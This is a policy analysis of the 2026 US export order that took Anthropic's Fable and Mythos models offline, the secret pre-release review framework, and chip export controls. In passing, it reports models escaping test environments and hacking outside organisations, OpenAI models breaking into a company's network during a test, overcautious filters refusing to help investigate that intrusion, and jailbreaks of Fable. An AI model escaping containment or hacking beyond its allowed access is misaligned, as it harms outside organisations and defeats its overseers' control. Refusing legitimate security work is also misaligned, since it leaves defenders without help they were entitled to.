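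Other basic facts are missing. Rasser wrote in late July that it was still unclear whether any third party had checked Amazon's claims. The person close to Anthropic who spoke to Reuters said the government had tested and approved Fable before its release. If so, officials either learned something important within three days or changed their minds about a risk they had accepted. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* could not establish which changes or assurances persuaded them to lift the restrictions.

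No one outside the government knows how much politics influenced the order. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic in a dispute over military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order. Rozenshtein (2026) reports in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking skills. This is consistent with retaliation, but also with officials acting on the one jailbreak that a credible company had brought to them.

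### Is answering a prompt an export?

Lutnick could act quickly under export law, but only by treating the use of a model over the internet as an export of that model. The legal argument for this has several steps, each with a weak point.

The order was an "is informed" letter. Kessler's office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), can use such a letter to tell one company privately that certain exports now require a licence, without the public consultation that a new regulation would need. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that BIS has used these letters fairly regularly for chip sales to China, usually to stop deals with particular buyers. Lutnick relied on a clause about military intelligence in a set of countries that includes China, Russia and Venezuela, but his order covered foreigners from every country, including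 allies. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds a factual basis for fearing foreign military intelligence but no precedent for a worldwide ban on that ground.

Lutnick cited a broader power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. In a letter from Representative Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that comes with this power. Kessler later told Congress that "is informed" letters need no interagency review. That may be true, but the 2018 Act may still require a review before Commerce controls a new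 technology.

Under the deemed-export rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States is treated as exporting it to that person's home country. The rule doesn't apply to permanent residents. For example, showing controlled blueprints to a French engineer who is in San Francisco on a temporary visa counts as exporting them to France.

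The rule fits model weights well, but Anthropic keeps those on its own servers. Rozenshtein points out that a control on weights would therefore affect only some of Anthropic's foreign employees, who might include the people needed to fix the flaw. To restrict customers' access, Commerce has to show that a model's answers also release controlled technology.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers this a stretch. A customer sends a prompt and receives text, but never sees the weights, architecture or source code. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is potential access to technology that the person never sees. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes a mismatch with older controls, since people abroad can use a model's abilities without the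 underlying technology leaving the country.

The government's best answer relies on distillation, in which a foreign laboratory can gain part of a model's ability by questioning it on a large scale, without obtaining the weights. Anthropic itself has warned that laboratories such as DeepSeek in China do this. Commerce can argue that if a model's responses can transfer its ability abroad, repeated access amounts to release.

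Harvard Law Review replies, by comparison with ordinary software, that a model's answers should not count as a release just because someone might distil them. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run object code, which people mostly can't. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct source code from object code, yet the deemed-export rule explicitly excludes object code.

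A second reply concerns cloud services. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have relied on those opinions ever since. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. The House would have had little need for the bill if BIS already had that power.

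Neither reply is decisive. Copying an ability through distillation may be more practical than recovering source code through reverse engineering, and courts might accept that an old rule should adapt. But the distillation argument justifies limits on mass querying far better than a ban that covers even a single question from a Canadian. Anthropic's classifiers were already screening for distillation, which was not what Amazon had complained about.

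Rozenshtein suggests another argument the government could make. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and those items include some software for cyberattacks. An answer containing attack code might therefore itself be technology, and sending it to a foreigner would clearly release it. But Lutnick's order named the models without specifying any kind of answer. To ban every answer because some might be dangerous, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous ones from the rest, and the two sides disagreed about whether the filters could.

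Rozenshtein called the government's authority "plausible" on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. Harvard Law Review, which had the text, called the legal backing "novel and uncertain". Its judgement carries more weight because the text showed that Commerce had paired a clause about certain countries' intelligence services with a ban on all foreigners. Sanctions law would have been no easier to use. It covers some cloud services, but Congress has exempted "informational materials", and a model's answers arguably qualify.

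A court nearly had to decide whether the order exceeded the government's statutory powers. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a US company that builds software for litigators, sued the government in Washington to have the order struck down on that ground. Some of Legion's developers are Canadians working in Canada. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* quotes the company's claim that the loss of Fable did "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm, because a small company cannot regain ground lost to competitors.

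The case, Legion LegalTech v. United States, ended without a ruling. Sawicki (2026), in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, reported on 7 July that Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims. With access restored, Legion no longer had an order to overturn. The case therefore left unresolved whether a prompt can be an export, and it produced no judgment to stop Commerce from reimposing the licence requirement.

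### A line drawn by citizenship

The order applied to people based on their nationality. It covered a British doctor and a Japanese bank's security team, but not an American criminal. A government worried about foreign spies has some reason to consider nationality, but nearly all foreigners are not spies, and spies can use an American's account. Americans also lost access because Anthropic could not separate them from foreign users. Shamir (2026), in *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, thinks it plausible that the government wanted Fable offline for everyone and used export controls because they were available.

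The partial restoration based access on a user's institution rather than citizenship. A German working for an approved American company could use Mythos 5 again, but a German bank could not. Commerce had evidently concluded that foreign employees of approved American companies were an acceptable risk. The new rule matched actual danger more closely than the first order had, although it still excluded foreign organisations with equally good security.

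Lutnick gave two aims for the final decision, both national. He wrote that Commerce had worked with Anthropic "to ensure alignment across the U.S. Government and strengthen America's leadership in AI". Bove paraphrased this as Fable's alignment with US interests, which is a stronger claim, since Lutnick was referring to agreement among American agencies. Two months later, Lutnick told Axios that Anthropic had "done what we asked" and was "back on the right side" (*Lutnick*, 2026).

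Allied politicians objected mostly to their dependence on such decisions. European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told Euronews (2026) that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners". *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable. In the same article, former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls the infrastructure can unplug it. The State of AI reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, also cited the shutdown as a warning about relying on American technology.

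Regnier's complaint is about fairness among allies, which is narrower than a universal value. A rule that exempted allies and cut off everyone else would resolve it, but a hospital in Kenya would still lose access. Many of the other politicians wanted their own countries to control access to the models they use. That would keep Washington from cutting off their citizens, but each new national model would also be another source of dangerous capabilities that someone would have to contain.

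European researchers disagreed about the remedy. In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich calls for a joint European effort on the scale of Airbus. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute believes Europe can't build models to rival Mythos or Fable, and proposes securing access through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by trade threats. A contract might not have helped in June, though, because Anthropic had to obey the order even though Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable.

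### Did customers move elsewhere?

Evidence of an actual shift is much weaker than the rhetoric. The European Commission released its Technological Sovereignty Package, whose aims include tripling the EU's data centre capacity, on 3 June, nine days before the order. Within four days of the shutdown, the press reported that the French developer Mistral was in talks to raise $3.5 billion, so the talks had probably begun earlier. The order strengthened the case for both efforts but did not cause them.

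Five US senators fear that customers who can't predict American decisions will adopt Chinese models. In their *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), published by Senator Gillibrand's office, they report that the share price of a Chinese laboratory on a US trade blacklist roughly doubled after the shutdown. The rise may show that investors also expected customers to switch, but it doesn't measure how many did, and the senators don't rule out other causes.

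They also describe a company that did turn to a Chinese model. OpenAI's models had broken into the company's network during a test in July, and American models refused to help it investigate. The company switched because of overcautious filters, not the export order. But a developer that fears another sudden order has a reason to make its filters stricter, as Anthropic did to get Fable back.

Shamir expected little immediate economic harm to Europe because GPT-5.5, which had similar abilities, remained available and most businesses didn't need the strongest model. He thought the damage would grow only if restrictions continued and the alternatives fell further behind. Eighteen days was too short to test this. Chinese models may not be a reliable alternative either. Business Standard reports that China's commerce ministry had met technology companies to discuss limits on exporting their best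 models.

### A fast stop, and what should follow it

The case for stopping first and investigating afterwards is serious. If a jailbreak exposes a new ability to attack software, attackers can use it immediately, and nobody can take back the answers they get. Repairs also lagged far behind Glasswing's discoveries, so an attacker with similar skills would have had many targets. Users can recover from a temporary shutdown more easily than a hospital can from ransomware. A broad shutdown is also quick, because officials don't have to work out which users are dangerous.

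An example with invented numbers shows the strength and the limit of this case. Suppose officials see a 5 percent chance that a jailbreak is serious. A serious one would cause $1 billion of damage a day, and a shutdown would cost users $20 million a day. The expected damage from leaving the model online is $50 million a day, so officials should switch it off. If tests then show that weaker models can do the same things, and officials lower their estimate to 1 percent, the expected damage falls to $10 million a day and they should switch the model back on.

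A stop that made sense on Friday can thus become a mistake by the following week, so somebody has to check whether it is still justified. In June both sides' experts were meeting by Monday, but Fable stayed off for another 16 days. The government can reply that it was waiting for a better classifier. Anthropic answers that every developer's safeguards are open to narrow jailbreaks, so recalling a model for each one would essentially halt new releases across the industry. Nobody has published a standard for telling a justified stop from a mistaken one.

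Rasser wants Congress to create an agency that would review the security of frontier models under the same process for every developer and have emergency powers designed for AI. He also asks for proper funding and safeguards to prevent an industry or political faction from gaining control of the agency. With such a body, Amazon's report would have gone to independent testers, who could have demanded a fix or suspended only the risky function before anyone considered a global shutdown.

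Dean Ball objects that the industry and its opponents would both pressure a licensing agency, and his objection applies to this proposal too. Rasser replies that the present system is already open to capture. In June one company's unpublished claims about another's product helped bring about a worldwide ban. Amazon was also an investor in Anthropic, and it is on Rasser's list of developers that the agency should review. An agency could still come under political pressure, but it would have to follow a procedure that outsiders could check.

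Rasser would also seek mutual recognition with allies, so that each country could accept the others' security reviews. This would give foreign users some standing in decisions like the one Washington made alone in June. Allied reviews would not always favour access, and a British one might have supported more caution, given the AI Security Institute's progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable. Allies would also have to agree on how much risk to accept, and share evidence that their intelligence services might prefer to keep secret.

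The administration has shown little interest in giving up its discretion. At the July hearing Kessler said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". He pointed to the voluntary review of new models under the president's June executive order, and added that companies now knew BIS had tools to limit a model's spread if they did not take part.

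## The US system of government review before release

The voluntary review that Kessler pointed to is based on Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic. The executive order invites AI developers to show the government their most capable models before other users get them. It rules out using the review as a licence requirement, but critics on the left and the right think the review already works as one.

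### How a model goes through the review

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to set up the following process.

1. The developer asks whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". Agencies measure the model's hacking skills with a classified benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, decides after consulting other officials.
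2. If the answer is yes, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before any "trusted partners" get the model. The government has to protect the developer's secrets during that time.
3. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, who get the model early, partly so that they can secure critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the partners' access, and the order sets no limit on how long everyone else then waits.

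The Congressional Research Service notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed voluntarily to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology access to major models for testing before and after release. Trump's order added a secret threshold, put an intelligence agency in charge of it, and gave the government a say in who gets a new model first.

The threshold measures only cyber skills, so it would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone design a pathogen. Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation* collects comments from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that welcomed the order. Theo Bearman, a researcher there, wants the threshold to include chemical, biological and nuclear risks as well as AI that speeds up AI research. O'Brien wants the NSA to consider models that companies use internally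 and never release. His concern soon looked justified, because by early August OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that some of their models had escaped from test environments and hacked outside organisations, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. A review tied to a planned release can come too late to prevent an accident during testing.

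The promise about licensing is narrow. Nothing "in this section" of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, but the government can still use powers from other laws, as Lutnick did with export law on 12 June. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue the government for breaking the promise.

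### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI went through something like this review five weeks before officials had finished the rules for it. It had planned to release GPT-5.6 to all users on 26 June, but at the government's request it began with a small group of vetted partners, whose details it shared with the authorities. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea" but added, "I just don’t like the idea of the government picking the customers," according to TechCentral. The company called the arrangement a short-term step and warned against making it permanent.

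On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch by OpenAI, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the left-leaning Center for American Progress. The public had waited twelve days, all of them in the trusted-partner stage, for which the order sets no time limit.

It is hard to tell whether the twelve days made anyone safer. Reports from CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, might have told the public what the government learned from its tests, but the centre had stopped publishing them, and by August members of Congress were asking why. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) describes a centre with $10 million a year and no permanent director. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. Two former officials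 told the AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Closer ties to the White House might bring the centre more money, but critics fear that officials could then soften its findings to please the industry.

### A framework the public cannot read

Officials finished the detailed rules, called the framework, on time. The White House discussed them with leading AI companies on 4 August, but an official who confirmed this to CBS News gave no details of the contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish the document.

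On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the Trump administration's rules on releasing AI models. It sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains the group's reasons. Allen argues that the executive branch now influences which companies can release products and which customers get them, without oversight from Congress or outside experts. The group also distrusts this administration because it has retaliated against AI companies before.

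The government answered on 30 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the government found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld every page. The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government wrote that releasing the withheld material could cause "grave damage to national security". The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* adds that the refusal came despite an agreement the two sides reached in September. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons as of early November.

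The government is also withholding a seven-page draft of the executive order, dated 24 May, nine days before Trump signed the final version, so the public has no official record of what changed in those nine days or why.

The other 28 records are messages telling AI developers which trusted partners the government had cleared for early access to a covered model. They run from 25 June, the day before the GPT-5.6 preview, to 17 September, so the government was approving customers before the framework existed and was still doing so weeks after officials had finished it. The records also partly clarify Altman's complaint. The government says it derived the lists of partners from confidential customer lists submitted to the White House cyber office, so it seems that developers proposed the customers and the government approved them. That is less intrusive than the government choosing the customers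 itself, but it still amounts to a veto.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A developer that knew the exact benchmark could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a hostile state could learn which skills worry the NSA. Neither risk explains why the public can't know how long a review may take after the first 30 days, or what a developer can do if it disagrees with the result. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a simple screen, based on a model's computing power or capabilities, so that developers know whether to expect a review.

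Unpublished rules are also easy to change. In November Trump removed Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who had carried out the order. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* reports that he had clashed with colleagues and industry over how to increase oversight without burdensome regulation. His acting successor is Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Kirsten Davies Tapped as Acting White House Cyber Director*. If she revises the framework, outsiders may not find out until another launch is delayed.

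### Can a developer decline?

A developer can legally ignore the framework without breaking any rule in the order. Just Security argues that Trump could not have made the review compulsory without a statute authorizing it, and that courts would quickly have blocked an attempt.

In practice, refusing could do a company serious harm. The Center for American Progress argues that the steps together created a licensing system, though no single step did. Commerce showed on 12 June that it could take a model offline, and two weeks later OpenAI changed its launch at the government's request. The think tank reads the export order as an implicit threat to every later model. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal institute, had suggested on 16 June that the ban might preview how the administration would regulate AI.

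The export order is weaker evidence of coercion than these critics suggest. Officials acted on Amazon's jailbreak, and there is no sign that Anthropic had refused a review. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved Fable before its release. If so, a developer can cooperate fully and still lose its model three days after launch. GPT-5.6 is a better example of coercion, because OpenAI gave up a planned launch and said publicly that it disliked the arrangement.

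The longer a developer expects a ban to last, the more pressure it feels to agree to a wait before release. A company that expects to earn $20 million a day from a new model would lose $240 million by agreeing to wait 12 days. An 18-day ban like June's would cost it $360 million, so on these figures alone it should agree only if it puts the chance of a ban above two-thirds. If it fears a 120-day ban, which would cost $2.4 billion, it should agree even if the chance is just over one in ten. Commerce has published no limit on the length of a ban, so a cautious company has to allow for a long one. The review is legally voluntary, but a large developer with a hosted model has strong reasons to treat it as compulsory.

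Dean Ball had predicted this when Trump signed the order. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, he called the system a de facto involuntary licensing regime. His main complaint was that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to pass. In that respect the system is worse than an ordinary licence such as a building permit, where the applicant can read the code and appeal a refusal. In June, OpenAI had only the government's request to guide it.

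Cairncross defended the informal approach in August, saying that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be "obsolete 48 hours after" it had gone through the necessary process. This is a reasonable objection to detailed technical rules, since a benchmark written into law could soon be useless. But a deadline for the reviewers or a right of appeal would not go out of date when models improve.

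### What the wait costs, and whom

The review barely slows invention, because the developer can keep training the next model while officials test the current one. The delay also does not accumulate. If every model comes out 30 days late, users are always one month behind. Developing a frontier model takes months, so 30 days is a small delay to accept for a chance to find serious dangers.

The review period may be too short. Bearman says outside evaluators working with AI companies have struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time they had. He wants evaluators to have longer access, and clear expectations of what a developer must do about their findings before passing the model on. The Congressional Research Service also sees a danger in the tests, because they would gather sensitive details about many companies' models in government systems that hackers would like to break into.

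A month's delay matters more when a rival is close behind. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that limits on releases could slow American innovation and help Chinese developers sell competing models abroad. The framework does not slow those competitors. At the August meeting the White House told American companies that it would exempt open-weight models, which anyone can download, including Chinese ones. A voluntary American programme could hardly have compelled Chinese developers to submit their models. But the exemption means that a model kept on a company's own servers, which the company can still switch off, gets more scrutiny before release than an open-weight model, which nobody can recall. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants reviews to be mandatory for both kinds of model.

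Large American developers have to wait for review, but if they know the process they can plan their launches around it. OpenAI said in June that it wanted "a repeatable process for future model releases". Smaller companies do not have that advantage. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House previewed the framework to selected technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked for the framework to be published, arguing that secrecy entrenches the largest laboratories.

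The direct burden on small developers is probably light for now. Few can train a model with hacking skills near the threshold, and those that publish their weights are exempt. But a start-up that wants to sell a powerful hosted model cannot tell investors whether the NSA will designate the model or how long a launch might then take, whereas OpenAI has been through the process.

Small firms can also lose out as customers. A trusted partner gets weeks with a better model while its competitors use the old one, and those competitors may not know that a list exists. The Center for American Progress imagines a worse case, in which the government approves the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee. It has no evidence that this has happened, but because the lists are secret, the public would have trouble finding out if it did.

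### May developers share models with allied testers?

The order does not mention allied governments and neither permits nor forbids sharing models with them. If a foreign testing agency counts as a "trusted partner", it comes after the US government in the order's sequence.

The administration has followed that sequence. Politico reported that Washington had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until American authorities had reviewed them, and a British official confirmed this to Bloomberg in September, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes a senior US official who called this "our policy with every new frontier model" and explained that the government wanted to secure American systems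 before sharing the models with partners.

Developers have been treated differently or have responded differently. Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, explaining that the model was available only to a set of US organisations. The institute did receive OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. So there is no complete ban on sharing, but developers cannot look up the rule. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the sharing of models with foreign governments among the points that the unpublished framework left unclear.

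The policy makes sense if the main danger is an attack on American networks in the first weeks. But it sidelines one of the best testers, the British institute, which built the simulated networks on which Mythos Preview demonstrated its capabilities and found the beginnings of a universal jailbreak of Fable. The institute's annual budget is about eight times that of the American centre, according to the Associated Press. The NSA has far greater resources, but it does not usually share its findings with foreign organisations such as hospitals in Britain or France.

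Allied defenders still use American models despite the restriction on testers. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO, the EU's cyber agency and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland among those with access to its cyber models. The Polish team used them to help find six flaws in the software of MikroTik routers, and the manufacturer released fixes. These fixes are available to anyone with an affected router, including Americans, so a country can also benefit from its allies' early access.

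### Ball's middle course and the case for a statute

Ball had set out his alternative before Trump signed the order. He opposed nationalisation because he doubted that taxpayers would pay the hundreds of billions of dollars that data centres alone would cost. He also opposed a licensing agency like the Food and Drug Administration because he thought it would concentrate too much power.

But Ball also wants some oversight of the companies. He accepts that light regulation served America well with computers and the internet, and he would still favour it by default, but he considers a model that can disable the software of power plants and banks a different kind of product. He proposes a national transparency standard for the gravest risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and more money for CAISI to test models for dangers to national security. Private organisations such as Model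 Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) and Apollo Research would inspect the largest developers to check that their safeguards match their claims.

The White House Accord includes a voluntary version of part of this. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. Public testing has not developed as Ball wanted, with a small budget and no published results.

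Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argues in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* that private inspectors lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace the government. Bearman worries that government evaluators may be too few to keep up with new models. Both can be right, and Ball also wants government testing alongside private audits. The main disagreement is over what happens when a test goes badly. Ball's plan would expose a developer whose safeguards fail, but it gives nobody the power to stop the release.

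The American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer introduced on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would give the government that power. Developers would have to submit covered models to the NSA before release and after substantial modifications. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for capabilities that enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying the model. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead.

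This answers some of Ball's objections. Reviewers would look only for a short list of catastrophic abilities, so they would not need the impossible breadth he fears in a general AI agency. The deadline would prevent a slow or hostile official from delaying an application indefinitely. His worry about political pressure remains, because the agency's recommendations could be unreasonable. The Center for American Progress would add judicial review, mandatory disclosure and possibly a congressional override to any power to restrict a model. With those additions, a statute would concentrate less power than the present arrangement, in which the administration writes the rules, keeps them secret and can change them at will.

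The bill lapses in January unless Congress passes it first. Later bills may find more support, since Democrats won both chambers in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking another bill, the FRONTIER Act, to expand the reporting of safety incidents and to require audits of AI systems that help build their successors. She may go ahead without her Republican co-author. Trump has rejected calls for coordinated regulation and could veto such a law. With at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, the Democrats would need Republican votes to override him.

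## Export controls on AI chips

Export controls on chips deny a rival the hardware to train a dangerous AI model, whereas a review before release begins only after the model exists. The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has changed how strict the limits are several times. By late 2026 it was willing to sell China one type of fairly advanced chip, but Beijing was blocking most shipments.

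### Why chips can be controlled

AI chips are easier to track than training methods or model weights because they have to be manufactured and shipped. Sellers can count their stock, and inspectors can check that the chips are still in the building where the buyer promised to install them. Training methods spread through published papers, and anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy the files.

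Very few firms can make the best AI chips. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a commentary otherwise sceptical of chip controls, notes that Nvidia dominates the design of advanced chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates their manufacture, and TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Only Nvidia is American, but the US foreign direct product rule also covers items made abroad with certain American technology. A chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan for a buyer in Malaysia can therefore need a licence from BIS, the US Commerce Department's export office.

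### Four years of changing rules

In October 2022 BIS began to require licences to export chips to China if their computing speed and the speed at which they exchange data with each other exceeded certain limits. It also restricted the machines for making such chips. Nvidia responded with versions that computed nearly as fast but exchanged data more slowly, and Chinese developers bought these legally for a year. In October 2023 BIS restricted those versions too. BIS also barred exports to other countries if the chips were for a company based in China, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Nvidia then designed a much weaker chip for the Chinese market, the H20.

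In January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing worldwide and divided countries into three tiers. The rule also covered the weights of certain advanced models, but exempted developers who had published their weights (Thompson Hine, *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule*, 2025).

The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, 48 hours before it would have taken effect, according to the research firm Kharon. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says industry and allied governments had protested against it. BIS stopped enforcement immediately but did not formally repeal the rule until November 2026. In doing so, it gave up the only export classification written for model weights. Harvard Law Review notes that such a classification could, in principle,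 have given Commerce another way to restrict Anthropic's models in June 2026.

The US administration reversed its policy on the H20 twice in 2025. In April it required a licence for the chip, and Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion for stock it could no longer sell. In July officials said they would grant licences. The next month Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from the permitted sales to China. Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20.

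In December 2025 President Trump went further and said Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a much more powerful chip. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) sets out the conditions BIS attached in January. Sales to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity shipped to US customers or reduce the supply to Americans. Buyers had to follow compliance procedures, and an independent US laboratory had to test the chips. The chips also incurred a 25 percent tariff when they entered the United States on their way to China.

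Washington approved ten Chinese buyers of Nvidia's H200 chips, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. But in July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) still described deliveries as negligible. By November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large imports, according to Reuters sources cited in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s and related chips to China, but did not explain why. It never had permission to sell its newer Blackwell chips there, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

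That same week the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed a gap that had let Chinese companies get around the controls without smuggling, by renting time on advanced chips in data centres in countries such as Malaysia. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops.

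The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores about 16,000, and about 750 of them reach the threshold. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports the same figure. A frontier training run uses tens of thousands of chips, so the limit also applies to customers using far fewer chips than frontier training requires.

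BIS's earlier advice that cloud services are not exports weakened the case for the June order against Anthropic, and it is also a problem for the new rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the rule a significant exception to that advice and notes that BIS had pressed for the Remote Access Security Act. According to National Law Review, BIS now claims that the October 2023 rule already prohibited these rentals. If it did, companies that relied on the earlier advice may have been breaking the law for three years. Unlike the June order, the new rule is at least based on the export of a physical chip.

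### The case for denial

The best-known argument for guarding chips comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. They argue that the amount of computing power used for a model largely determines its ability, much as the amount of fissile material influences a bomb's yield, and cite a correlation of over 95 percent between computing power and performance on standard tests. They also credit export controls with helping to make nuclear, chemical and biological catastrophes rare.

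The proposed system would start with records. A seller would apply for a licence naming the chips and the recipient, and the owner would report every resale or move. Inspectors would compare the records with what they found on site, helped by cameras that reveal any tampering.

Chips could also report their location, which they can estimate from the time signals take to reach them from known landmarks. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a chip that replies to a landmark's signal within one millisecond cannot be more than about 100 kilometres away. Chips might also be designed to stop working unless they regularly receive a new cryptographic permit. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope these measures will reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, though they do not expect perfect security.

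They mainly want to keep chips from terrorists and other rogue actors, who might use AI to make a pathogen. They would handle rivalry between great powers through deterrence. If either the United States or China tried to gain total dominance through AI, the other could sabotage the project, for instance by hacking the data centre, and the fear of sabotage would discourage both from trying. They also hope to persuade China to guard its own chips, much as the United States helped secure uranium in Russia after the Soviet collapse.

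Since 2022, American policy has had a different aim and has restricted ordinary Chinese companies, most of which have no interest in pathogens. The argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* therefore supports tracking chips and stopping smugglers much better than it supports holding back a whole country's AI industry. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues more directly for restricting China, and has compared selling it advanced chips to selling nuclear weapons.

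### Where the nuclear analogy fails

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, called comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons "stupid", according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons*. He had a commercial interest in rejecting the comparison, but critics who don't sell chips also find fault with it.

Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, accept that AI and nuclear technology both need physical inputs that few actors control. But a country can run a nuclear power station without enriching uranium to bomb grade. This has let the United States pursue agreements that supply nearly 50 countries with nuclear fuel in return for a promise not to enrich it. AI has no equivalent line between its civilian and military uses. *Draconian measures can increase the risk*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, adds that restricting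 AI chips affects far more activities than restricting uranium, because large quantities of uranium have only two main uses, bombs and electricity.

The AI Frontiers commentary adds that China can learn to make better chips, whereas a country without uranium deposits cannot create them. It also argues that a nuclear weapon's value is binary, since even one old bomb transforms a state's position. In its view, AI becomes more useful by degrees, so a country with somewhat worse chips still gets much of the benefit.

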